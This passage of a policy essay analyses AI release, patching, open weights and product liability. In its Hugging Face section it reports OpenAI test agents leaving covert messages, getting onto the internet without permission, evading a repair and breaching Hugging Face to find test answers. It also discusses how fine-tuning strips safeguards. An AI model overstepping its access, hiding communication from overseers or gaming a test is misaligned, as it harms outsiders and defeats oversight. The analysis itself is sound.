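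China went further in February 2025, when its industry ministry and market regulator tightened the rules on cars with driver assistance. A manufacturer must register an update with the ministry before sending it, and needs approval if the update changes the main technical characteristics the ministry approved. If the update repairs a safety defect, the manufacturer must also file a recall plan. In March, a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance crashed, killing three people. The ministry then called in carmakers and told them to test such systems thoroughly and not to exaggerate what they could do. Reuters, which saw a transcript of the meeting, reported that companies could no longer use remote updates to test and improve driver assistance on customers' cars without approval.

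The American system is fastest when faulty software is already on the road. A three-week approval would have lengthened Waymo's school bus repair from 56 days to 77, leaving the fault on the road longer unless the company restricted its taxis in the meantime. A rule could avoid most of this delay by letting manufacturers return to an approved version or switch off a feature without asking first. Neither step puts untested software on the road, as a new repair does. The Smith article cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning that a software fix for a hardware problem can introduce new problems.

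California's 2026 regulations fall in between. They add safety readiness criteria to the permits for driverless cars and expand reporting duties and enforcement tools. They apply to companies such as Waymo, but not to the driver assistance in an ordinary Tesla.

### Has remote repair reduced testing?

Remote repair has probably made recalls cheaper and quicker and increased the share of cars that get fixed. No study seems to show that it has led carmakers to test less before release. China's ministry evidently feared that companies were using customers as testers, but its concern does not establish that testing declined.

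The growth in over-the-air recalls doesn't show whether carmakers test their software less before release. More cars now run on software that their makers can change remotely, so the number of these recalls would have risen even if every company had tested as before. Some of them probably replaced workshop visits for faults that carmakers would have had to repair anyway. Companies may also recall cars more readily when doing so is cheap, in which case the increase would partly reflect greater care after release.

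Waymo's record is at most suggestive evidence that it relied on quick fixes. The school bus fault arrived with a new release, which fits that explanation, but any company that changes complicated software will sometimes break something. The second freeway recall is more worrying, because by then Waymo knew about the fault and had its own data on 13 cases, yet it returned to the freeways with a remedy that did not last. Overconfidence in the repair would explain this, as would roadworks too varied for Waymo's tests or pressure to restore a popular service.

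Carmakers gained the ability to update their cars remotely at different times, so researchers could compare each company's software faults per car before and after the change with those of companies that could not yet send remote updates. Mechanical faults such as cracked axles would serve as a control, because software updates can't repair them. If software faults in newly sold cars rose and mechanical faults did not, remote repair would be a likely cause, although researchers would also have to account for the growing amount of software in each car. Recall reports alone would not be enough, because they leave out faults that companies fixed quietly as ordinary improvements.

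## Harms and releases that cannot be patched

Waymo could update every one of its taxis because it owned them all, and some faults still came back. Patches can fail in more basic ways. A patch can't undo a death or the leak of a file, and a developer can't patch copies of a model on other people's computers. A patch also comes too late if nobody notices the fault until the harm is done. Sometimes people rely on a faulty system so heavily that switching it off would hurt them more than the fault does.

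### Harm that outlasts the repair

Deaths are the clearest case of permanent harm, but it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused one. The New York Times counted mental health crises that occurred during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of the people involved died. If the chatbot contributed to their deaths, rolling back GPT-4o could not undo them.

Leaked data is easier to document, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data from the platform into a public dataset. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models also downloaded four private code repositories and could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

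Some harms can be repaired. If a password is stolen, the company can replace it, which makes the old one useless. The company can also delete a public dataset, but it can't recover the copies that people have already made. The same fault can therefore do temporary or permanent harm, depending on what it exposes.

In the earlier release model, a patch on day 4 cut a flaw's harm from 20 units to 4. If the flaw were a leak that did all 20 units of harm on the first day, the patch would prevent none of it. A developer that bore all the harm should then spend 3.00 on care instead of 1.61, the same as if it had no patch.

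### Weights on other people's computers

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI could put an earlier version of GPT-4o back in service, but it could not take back gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Each copy runs without contacting OpenAI, so the company cannot see how people use it.

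The developer can publish a corrected version, but this helps only people who install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that there is no guarantee that users will do so. Some will have built products on the old version and won't want to test everything again. Someone who uses a model for fraud has no reason to install a version that refuses to help. New versions therefore work better against accidents than against misuse. Warnings also help only if people act on them, and they may tell attackers which version to look for.

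Licence terms can forbid harmful uses and give the developer grounds to sue, if it can find the person responsible. But Tse and colleagues note that people who modify a model and upload the result often drop the original restrictions. The developer can also stop distributing the old version, which makes it harder to find, but Casper and colleagues report that hosting platforms struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules.

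Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. They have an interest in open release but accept that nobody can reverse it. They say that if a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, hosting platforms and others around the developer have to respond.

Stolen weights are equally hard to recover. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly online. A thief who takes a hosted model's weights gets the model without the filters and system prompt that the developer runs alongside it. A developer that relies on those protections may never have made the model itself safe to release. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tightened access to its weights and quarantined those of the research model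 mainly responsible.

### Whether safeguards survive further training

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out its filters, so the only safeguards left are those trained into the weights. Further training, called fine-tuning, can remove those too. A company might also use fine-tuning to adapt a model to legal work.

Current methods of making safeguards resist tampering are weak. Casper and colleagues found that developers of these methods often report that their safeguards survive thousands of steps of hostile training. When other researchers tested the methods, the best survived only several hundred steps, which take little work to run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same estimate. According to Tse and colleagues, even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards.

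The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. But one skilled person can remove them and share the altered model with everyone else.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data in the first place works better. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering method that took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work for whole technical fields, such as weapons-relevant biology, but it does not make a model reliably refuse harmful requests, and one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss had little effect. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt.

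A developer can filter training data only before training. If it finds after publishing the model that it needed to do so, it has to train a new model, and the old one stays in circulation.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open weights leaves much of the problem in place, because hosted models can also lose their safeguards when customers can fine-tune them. Researchers have removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, as well as from the open-weight Llama 2. The paper has a fair point about how easily safeguards come off, but a company that hosts a model can shut down its fine-tuning service and delete the altered versions, whereas the publisher of open weights can't.

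Open weights also help defenders. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had begun to contain and reconstruct the July attack with its own open-source models before the two companies made contact.

The developer of an open model can't count on fixing it after release, which is a reason to take more care beforehand. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could become if someone trained it for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such a test, though some developers may have run one privately. If most did not, then being unable to patch a model is not enough to make its developer careful, probably because others bear most of the harm.

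### The Hugging Face breach

A developer that can stop its model at any moment still has to notice that something is wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. The main model involved was a research model it never intended to release. Agents, meaning copies of the models working on separate tasks, began leaving messages for one another and found ways onto the internet, where they looked for the answers to the test.

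| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 5–8 | OpenAI repairs the system that the agents were misusing, and they get around the repair |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
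| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI contacted the company. OpenAI said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. The dates OpenAI published a month later support Reuters' account of how long the delay lasted.

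Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own, so OpenAI's power to shut down its test did nothing to limit the break-in. A fault lasts for the time it takes to notice it plus the time to repair it. If a company needs nine days to notice and one day to repair, cutting the repair to an hour shortens the total by less than 10%, while halving the time to notice shortens it by 45%. A company that relies on quick repair therefore depends mostly on noticing faults quickly.

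OpenAI's repair in early July shows that a developer can also fix symptoms quickly without knowing their cause. The security team closed one route, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the system, and the company resumed its tests. But the leaders of that response did not know how the agents were communicating, and by July 8 the agents had set up a new message board.

OpenAI says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Reuters reports that OpenAI runs so many tests at once that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. But part of the cause was visible in advance. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on tasks they could not do, so they kept looking for answers.

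OpenAI may have missed earlier signs too. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses Two Months Before Major Hack* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence in September that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the company's servers as early as May 13. OpenAI said its August report had covered the event, but researchers thought the activity went further than the report described. They found no evidence that this probing succeeded or formed part of the July attack. OpenAI's staff reportedly learned that their AI was responsible for another incident, involving the software library RubyGems, only after an outside safety group found it.

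In the economic models of bug reporting, people who run into a fault know whose product it is. Hugging Face was not a customer in the test and had no way to tell whose agent had attacked it. The breach also shows that testing can harm outsiders. A company that tests a dangerous model for longer, with its safeguards off, needs to contain it more securely as well.

### When people depend on a faulty system

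OpenAI could have switched off GPT-4o at any time, but users' objections delayed its retirement by six months.

Suppose a fault does 1 unit of harm a week and a replacement is 26 weeks away. Withdrawing the system now would prevent 26 units of harm, which is worthwhile if users would lose 10 units by switching to something else. A year later, users may have built their work around the system and stand to lose 40 units, so the same fault would no longer justify withdrawing it. Keeping the faulty system running can then be the right decision, even if releasing it was a mistake.

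Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications are built on a few open models, a flaw in one model spreads to every application that uses it. Each business then has to decide separately whether to rebuild its product, and some will no longer have anyone who knows how.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a piece of wild land if nobody could restore it afterwards. Developing it now removes the option of preserving it if it later turns out to be worth preserving. They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to develop than one who ignores that prospect. Claude Henry published a similar result, known as the irreversibility effect, the same year. According to the OECD, waiting has this value when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and an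 opportunity to learn.

Publishing weights can meet all three conditions. Suppose a published model would bring 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of a fault that would let people misuse it and do 30 units of harm per period. Nobody could withdraw the model after its release.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 2 × (10 − 0.3 × 30) | 2 |
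| Wait one period, learn nothing, then publish | 10 − 0.3 × 30 | 1 |
| Wait one period, learn whether the fault exists, publish only if it doesn't | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |

A developer that ignored learning would publish now, because 2 is better than 1 or nothing, while one that expected to learn would wait for 7. Learning is worth 6 units to a developer that has waited, the difference between 7 and 1, which economists call the quasi-option value. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes it from the option value used in finance, which is the net gain from keeping the choice open. Here that gain is 5, the difference between 7 and 2.

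In this example, publishing now has a positive expected value if the chance of a fault is below about 33%, but it is only better than waiting to learn more if that chance is below 20%. A developer that asks only whether the benefits exceed the harms will publish too soon when the chance is between 20% and 33%.

Delaying a model's release can also cause permanent losses. A hospital might have used the model to protect itself from an attack that happened during the delay. If an equally capable open model is already available, publishing another may add little harm. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring this added risk, but warn that many small increases can add up to a large one.

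### Learning from a small release

Arrow and Fisher's argument is weaker for faults that show up only in use, because a developer may learn nothing about them by waiting. If the developer learned nothing, waiting in the example would be worth 1 and publishing immediately would be worth 2.

A small release on the developer's own servers can be better than either. Suppose the developer first lets a tenth of the users try the model. The benefit in that period is 1 unit and the expected harm is 0.9, so the trial itself is worth 0.1. If the trial always reveals the fault, the developer publishes only safe models in the second period, and the total over both periods is 7.1. If it reveals the fault only half the time, the total is 4.1. The trial is better than publishing immediately if it has more than a 15% chance of catching the fault.

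The trial does not always need to be small. With a 30% chance of a fault, letting everyone use the hosted model in the first period would be worth 8, because users gain slightly more than they lose even before anyone finds the fault. With a 40% chance, the small trial is worth 5.8 and the large one 4. The first release should be smaller when the possible fault is worse.

Z.AI took this approach with its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in 2026. Tse and colleagues report that the company first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

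A trial of a hosted model may miss misuse that is possible only with downloaded weights. Casper and colleagues discuss letting trial users fine-tune the hosted version with few restrictions so the developer can watch for realistic misuse before releasing the weights, though a determined criminal might still wait for the release.

### How much care each release needs

The release model gives a rough sense of scale. As before, suppose a flaw does 1 unit of harm a day for 20 days unless someone fixes it, a patch costs 1, and the developer bears all the harm. For published weights that nobody updates, suppose the harm lasts 100 days because old copies stay in use.

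| Release | Loss from a flaw | Efficient chance of a flaw | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted update, fixed on day 4 | 5 | 20% | 1.61 |
| Published weights, half the users update on day 4 | 13 | 8% | 2.56 |
| Hosted update, nobody notices the flaw until day 16 | 17 | 6% | 2.83 |
| Published weights, nobody updates | 100 | 1% | 4.61 |

A hosted update with a hard-to-notice fault needs slightly more care than published weights that half the users promptly replace, so developers should not treat every hosted update as easy to correct. An update that might make a chatbot rude needs ordinary tests, a gradual rollout and a working rollback. One that might encourage self-harm in private conversations, or expose customers' data, needs testing closer to what a developer would do if it could not patch the model afterwards.

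Published weights need the most care. The developer has to test the model with its safeguards removed, and decide before training which dangerous knowledge to leave out. A company that keeps a powerful model on its own servers needs to run some of the same tests, in proportion to the chance that someone will steal the weights.

In the table, the amount of care rises less than threefold from the easiest case to the hardest, while the chance of a flaw falls by a factor of 20. This follows from the assumption that each unit of care removes the same proportion of the remaining flaws. In practice, testing probably gets harder as the remaining flaws get rarer. A developer that can't get the chance of a serious flaw down to 1% can still offer its AI model as a hosted service, where a chance of 6% or even 20% may be acceptable.

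## Duties to warn, update and recall after sale

Product liability is the main body of law that makes companies pay for injuries their products cause. An injured person who sues the maker or seller must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A kettle that scalds someone may have a manufacturing defect (a worker left out a screw), a design defect (the designer specified a weak handle) or an inadequate warning (the maker didn't warn buyers that the lid gets hot).

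In a negligence claim, the injured person must also show that the company was careless, whereas under strict liability the company pays regardless of how careful it was. American courts mostly reserve true strict liability for manufacturing defects, and judge designs and warnings by tests closer to negligence.

Traditionally, liability depended on a product's condition on the day of sale, because the maker of a kettle, for example, has no control over it afterwards. A company that runs its own chatbot keeps control of it, so the rules that apply after sale matter much more to that company.

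### The American duty to warn

In the United States, this law comes mainly from state courts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises it in Restatements, which courts may follow or ignore. *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, 1997) reproduces the product liability text the institute approved in May 1997. Sections 1 to 8 deal with defects at the time of sale and sections 9 to 11 with what happens later, according to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*.

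Section 10 makes a seller liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have warned. That requires four conditions, and an AI developer's position depends on whether it hosts the model:

| Condition | Hosted chatbot | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk of harm | Complaints and conversation logs can reveal it | The developer cannot see how people use their copies |
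| The seller can identify the people at risk and assume they are unaware of it | Account records identify most of them | Many downloaders are anonymous |
| A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it | A message in the app | A notice on the download page |
| The risk justifies the burden of warning | The burden is light | The burden is light, but so is the likely benefit |

The drafters wrote these conditions to limit the duty. Law Journal Newsletters (2003) quotes a description of post-sale warnings as "timeless" and a "monster duty", because a manufacturer might have to keep track of machines it sold decades ago. A developer with a list of its users does not have this problem. After the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI could have written to everyone who had used the flattering version, and section 10 would arguably have required this if the danger was substantial.

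The leading case for a duty after sale is *Comstock v. General Motors*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1959. A customer had brought a 1953 Buick to a dealer because its brakes had failed. An employee forgot about the brakes while moving the car and crushed the leg of a mechanic, Robert Comstock. General Motors already knew that a seal in that model's power brakes could fail. It had told dealers to repair the cars that came in, but had not warned the owners. The court reasoned that if a company must warn of a danger it knows about at the time of sale, it must also warn promptly if it learns soon afterwards of a hidden defect that threatens life.

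General Motors did something like silent patching, but its repairs reached only the cars that owners happened to bring in. A patch to a hosted system reaches every user, so a warning matters mostly to people the fault has already affected, such as someone who stopped taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice.

A company can't always avoid the duty to warn by not looking for dangers. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth, the New Jersey Supreme Court said a manufacturer may have to notify consumers of dangers it learned about later and of dangers it should have learned about (quoted in Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*).

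Not every state goes as far as section 10, which can apply even if the product was sound when sold. Pennsylvania's Superior Court declined to adopt it in a case about a refrigeration system from 1964. The plaintiff argued that the manufacturer, Frick, should have told the owner about safety parts that came into use later. In another accident case, the federal district court in New Hampshire asked both sides to address whether the state would recognise a continuing duty to warn at all.

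### The narrow duty to recall

Section 11 is much weaker. It makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly.

Michigan law treats warning and recalling differently. In *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995), a worker was injured on a press brake, a machine that bends sheet metal, which the defendant had built in 1964. He argued that the company should have recalled the machine or refitted it with later safety equipment. The court refused to recognise such a duty. It reasoned that the worker could already sue over any defect the machine had in 1964, and that a duty to refit machines that weren't defective when built would oblige the company to keep improving them as technology advanced. The court also thought that legislatures and agencies were better placed to weigh the cost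 of recalls, as the US road safety regulator does for vehicles.

These reasons fit a hosted AI system poorly. The developer doesn't have to find 20-year-old machines and send engineers to them, and it often has a better version already running. The idea of a time "after sale" may not even apply to a chatbot that answers a new request every few seconds. A developer that knows of a fault and keeps serving the model is arguably supplying a defective product again with each answer, so the stricter rules for defects at sale would apply.

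Some states are more demanding than section 11. California's standard jury instructions include a claim for negligently failing to recall or retrofit a product, and many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are in California's courts.

### Why a later fix usually isn't evidence

If a company patches a chatbot after it has hurt someone, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the injured person from using the patch in federal court to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The court can admit the patch as evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the company denies it.

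The rule exists so that companies won't be afraid to make repairs. Suppose a fault has already led to 20 claims of $1 million each and will lead to 10 more unless the company fixes it. A claimant has a 40% chance of winning, or 60% if the jury hears about a fix. The fix costs $1 million.

| | Company leaves the fault | Company fixes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Jury may hear about the fix | 30 × 40% = $12 million | 20 × 60% + 1 = $13 million |
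| Jury may not hear about it | 30 × 40% = $12 million | 20 × 40% + 1 = $9 million |

The company fixes the fault only if the fix can't be used as evidence in court. The fix prevents 10 injuries, but it also cuts the expected cost of releasing the fault from $12 million to $9 million, so the company has less reason to find it before release. In this example, the rule would increase total injuries only if it made faulty releases more than 50% more common, because each one injures 20 people instead of 30.

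In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule excluding evidence of later repairs doesn't apply to strict liability claims. It thought that a company selling thousands of units would be foolish to leave a defect in place and invite more lawsuits just to keep evidence of a repair from a jury. If that is right, the main effect of the federal rule is to make early release cheaper.

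The federal rule also covers only fixes made after the claimant's injury. If the flattery harmed a claimant on April 26, 2025, the claimant could not use OpenAI's April 28 rollback to prove a defect. A claimant harmed by the milder flattery in June might be able to use it, because the rollback came before the injury.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove fault, but it does less to protect companies that explain their mistakes. Several federal courts have distinguished a repair from the investigation that led to it, and have let juries see the investigation. OpenAI's detailed account of the GPT-4o update it rolled back, which describes the launch as "the wrong call", could therefore be more damaging in court than the rollback itself. A cautious legal department would tell the company to patch quickly and say little, which would leave other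 developers with less to learn from.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and treats control after sale as central. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The EU corrected this date in May from the original December 9.

The directive now expressly counts software as a product. A recital, which Lexaris reproduces, says this applies whether the software is on a device or in the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free services are also covered if a company supplies them in the course of business. But the recital excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. A chatbot is software, but its answers closely resemble information, so a company accused of giving dangerous medical advice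 may argue that the fault lay in the content, not the product.

An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product's ability to keep learning affects it.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The European Union removes that defence for software under the manufacturer's control, which includes software the manufacturer is able to update. It applies this rule to defects caused by faulty updates and by the lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. So an AI developer that can still update its model stays liable if an update makes it defective, even if the model was safe at release.

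The directive's treatment of open weights is less clear. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers may well be acting commercially. The company can publish an update but can't install it on other people's copies, and it is unclear from the text whether this counts as control. Anyone who substantially modifies a model outside the original maker's control and then supplies it commercially also becomes a manufacturer, which could include a business that removes safeguards by fine-tuning.

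The directive also makes evidence easier to get. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or causation when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. These rules matter a lot for AI because only the developer knows which tests it ran.

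European courts will consider recalls when they judge whether a product was defective, which is roughly the opposite of the American approach to later fixes. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so an ordinary update is fairly safe for the company. But a company that openly recalls a model may help the people who sue it, so it would prefer to call the change an improvement.

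The directive compensates only individuals. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have claimed for the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The directive also doesn't compensate someone who only loses money by following a chatbot's tax advice.

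The directive makes companies liable for missing updates but doesn't require them to supply any. That duty comes from a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, as the act's preamble explains in Prighter's *Recital 31*. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report an actively exploited security flaw within 24 hours of learning of it, then send a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available. These deadlines concern security, so they would not have applied to GPT-4o's flattery.

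### Which countries have adopted it

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many governments are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting theirs. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

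Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament has since passed the law, on October 8, and that the government published it on October 27. Austria had still not sent a government bill to parliament by December 4. In countries that miss the deadline, the old national rules will probably still apply for a while. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, advises Austrian software makers to prepare as though the new law already applied, because the directive leaves countries little freedom to change it.

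EU countries can still choose whether to keep the development risk defence, under which a company isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, list nine countries that have kept it, including Germany and the Netherlands, whereas Finland's draft leaves it out. An AI developer could use the defence for rare faults that appear only at scale. But the directive also applies the test to the period when the company still controls the product, so the company can no longer rely on the defence once complaints or logs make a fault discoverable.

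Finland's approach can't make a company find undetectable defects, but it could lead the company to release its model to fewer people at first, because the company will pay for whatever goes wrong.

The European Commission dropped a separate European law on AI liability in 2025, and the directive does not revive it. Members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring it back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

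### Is a chatbot a product in American courts?

The most important ruling so far came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case and held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, rather than about the ideas or expressions in it.

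That line is close to the European one between software and information, and it is hard to draw for a language model. Failing to check a child's age is a design fault regardless of the app's output, but a tendency to agree with a suicidal user shows up only in the output, even though the developer trained it into the model. The ruling also only allowed the case to go ahead, and other courts don't have to follow it.

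No jury will decide the matter in that case, because Character.AI settled. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, adds that courts have refused to give chatbots the protection of Section 230, a US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that Character.AI was bankrupt in October 2026, after the lawsuits and weak revenue.

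OpenAI now faces the larger group of cases. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself claim that ChatGPT was defective and that the company failed to warn of its dangers. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch before a competitor. If they prove this, the case would test fairly directly whether a court will penalise a company for taking too little care before release.

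California has combined many such cases into one coordinated proceeding. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. That accusation can apply whether or not a chatbot is legally a product, since a company can also mislead people about a service. The states also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

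A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known about his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Section 10 concerns warnings about a dangerous product rather than a dangerous user, but both kinds of warning depend on what a company should learn from the conversations it hosts.

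Congress could act before the courts do. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that cause harm. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

### Which duties raise care before release

A duty that begins when the company discovers a fault does little for the people the fault has already hurt. Suppose a release has a 50% chance of containing a fault that would injure 40 people before the company noticed it, and another 60 if the company never fixed it. Each injury costs $100,000. The fix costs $200,000, and a test before release that would certainly catch the fault costs $1 million. This example ignores reputation for now.

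| The company must pay for | Its expected bill if it skips the test | Does it test? | Does it repair? | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | $0 | No | No | $5 million |
| Harm after discovery | $0.1 million | No | Yes | $2.1 million |
| All harm | $2.1 million | Yes | No need | $1 million |

A duty to repair defects after discovery is far better than no duty, since it prevents 60 injuries in each faulty release. But it rewards a quick patch and gives the company no reason to run a test that would have been worth its cost. Liability for the original defect gives the company that reason. In the release model, making a developer bear all the harm instead of a quarter of it cuts the total cost from 3.19 to 2.61. The developer can still patch, but it takes more care beforehand.

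Full liability doesn't force companies to test without limit. If the test cost $3 million, a company that paid for all the harm would skip it, launch, and repair the fault when it appeared, which would also cost society the least. This is the strongest reason to prefer full liability to a ban on early release.

American negligence law should reach the same result, because a court would consider it careless to skip a $1 million test that was worth $2.1 million. But the injured person has to find out which tests the company skipped and convince a jury that they would have worked. Ramakrishnan suggests letting claimants go to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model does something that would be a serious wrong or a crime if a person did it, or clearly breaks legitimate expectations of safety. He still prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because AI models have large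 benefits for people who don't pay for them, and a developer that paid for every harm but collected only some of the benefits might release too little.

Fear of lawsuits can still make companies look for fewer faults, since a company that never ran a test has no bad result to disclose. Europe's presumptions reduce the advantage of not testing when proof is very difficult, but they don't remove it. Ramakrishnan therefore considers liability after the event inadequate by itself and wants regulators or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating risks.

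The other weakness is that a company can lose only what it has. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the owners' expected loss is $500,000. Character.AI was once worth a billion dollars, and anyone with an unpaid claim against it now has to wait with its other creditors. The European directive lets governments set up compensation schemes for people whose claims fail because the company is insolvent, preferably without using public money. Such a scheme would help victims but wouldn't make start-ups more careful.

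### Liability insurance

Insurance can cover harm that a small company couldn't afford, but it can also undo the incentive that liability creates. The company in the last table pays for all the harm, so it runs the $1 million test. If it buys insurance that covers everything above the first $500,000 of claims, skipping the test costs it an expected $350,000 (a 50% chance of paying $500,000 in claims and $200,000 for the repair). It will therefore skip the test, and its insurer should expect to pay out $1.75 million.

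The insurer has good reason to prevent this. It could send someone to check whether the company ran the test, and cut the premium by $1.75 million if it did. The company would then gain $2.1 million from a $1 million test, so the arrangement is worthwhile as long as the inspection costs less than $1.1 million. American boiler insurers have worked this way since the 19th century, when they began sending engineers to inspect the boilers they covered.

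AI models are harder for insurers to assess than boilers. Inspectors have a long record of boiler explosions to learn from, but insurers have little data on chatbots that encourage self-harm or agents that break into other companies. If they can't tell careful developers from careless ones, they will charge everyone a similar premium or refuse to cover the risk. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury, all of which the directive now includes, and to look closely at the exclusions.

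Excluding a harm from a developer's insurance might improve safety more than covering it. A developer with plenty of money will test for an excluded harm as carefully as a company with no insurance, because it would have to pay for the damage itself. A developer with little money may deploy anyway, so requiring small companies to hold insurance from an insurer that inspects them would probably work better.

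## Commitments that could restore care before release

Liability makes a developer pay after its system has hurt someone, while a commitment would settle before launch what will happen if the system turns out to be faulty. The simplest commitment would be a promise to withdraw the system, but that promise becomes harder to keep once people rely on the system and would rather have a patch.

### If withdrawal were certain

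In the release model, a developer that bears a quarter of the harm and expects a good patch releases a flawed system half the time. Suppose a law guaranteed that it would have to withdraw a flawed system instead of patching it. The flaw would still do 4 units of harm before the withdrawal, and the developer would lose 10 units of value because it could no longer sell the system. It would expect to lose 11 from a flaw (the 10 plus a quarter of the harm), compared with 2 if it could patch the flaw.

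| What follows a flaw | Care | Chance of a flaw | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch that works as expected | 0.69 | 50% | 3.19 |
| A patch that works more slowly than expected | 0.69 | 50% | 7.19 |
| Certain withdrawal | 2.40 | 9% | 3.67 |
| Withdrawal one time in ten, otherwise a patch that works | 1.06 | 34% | 3.10 |

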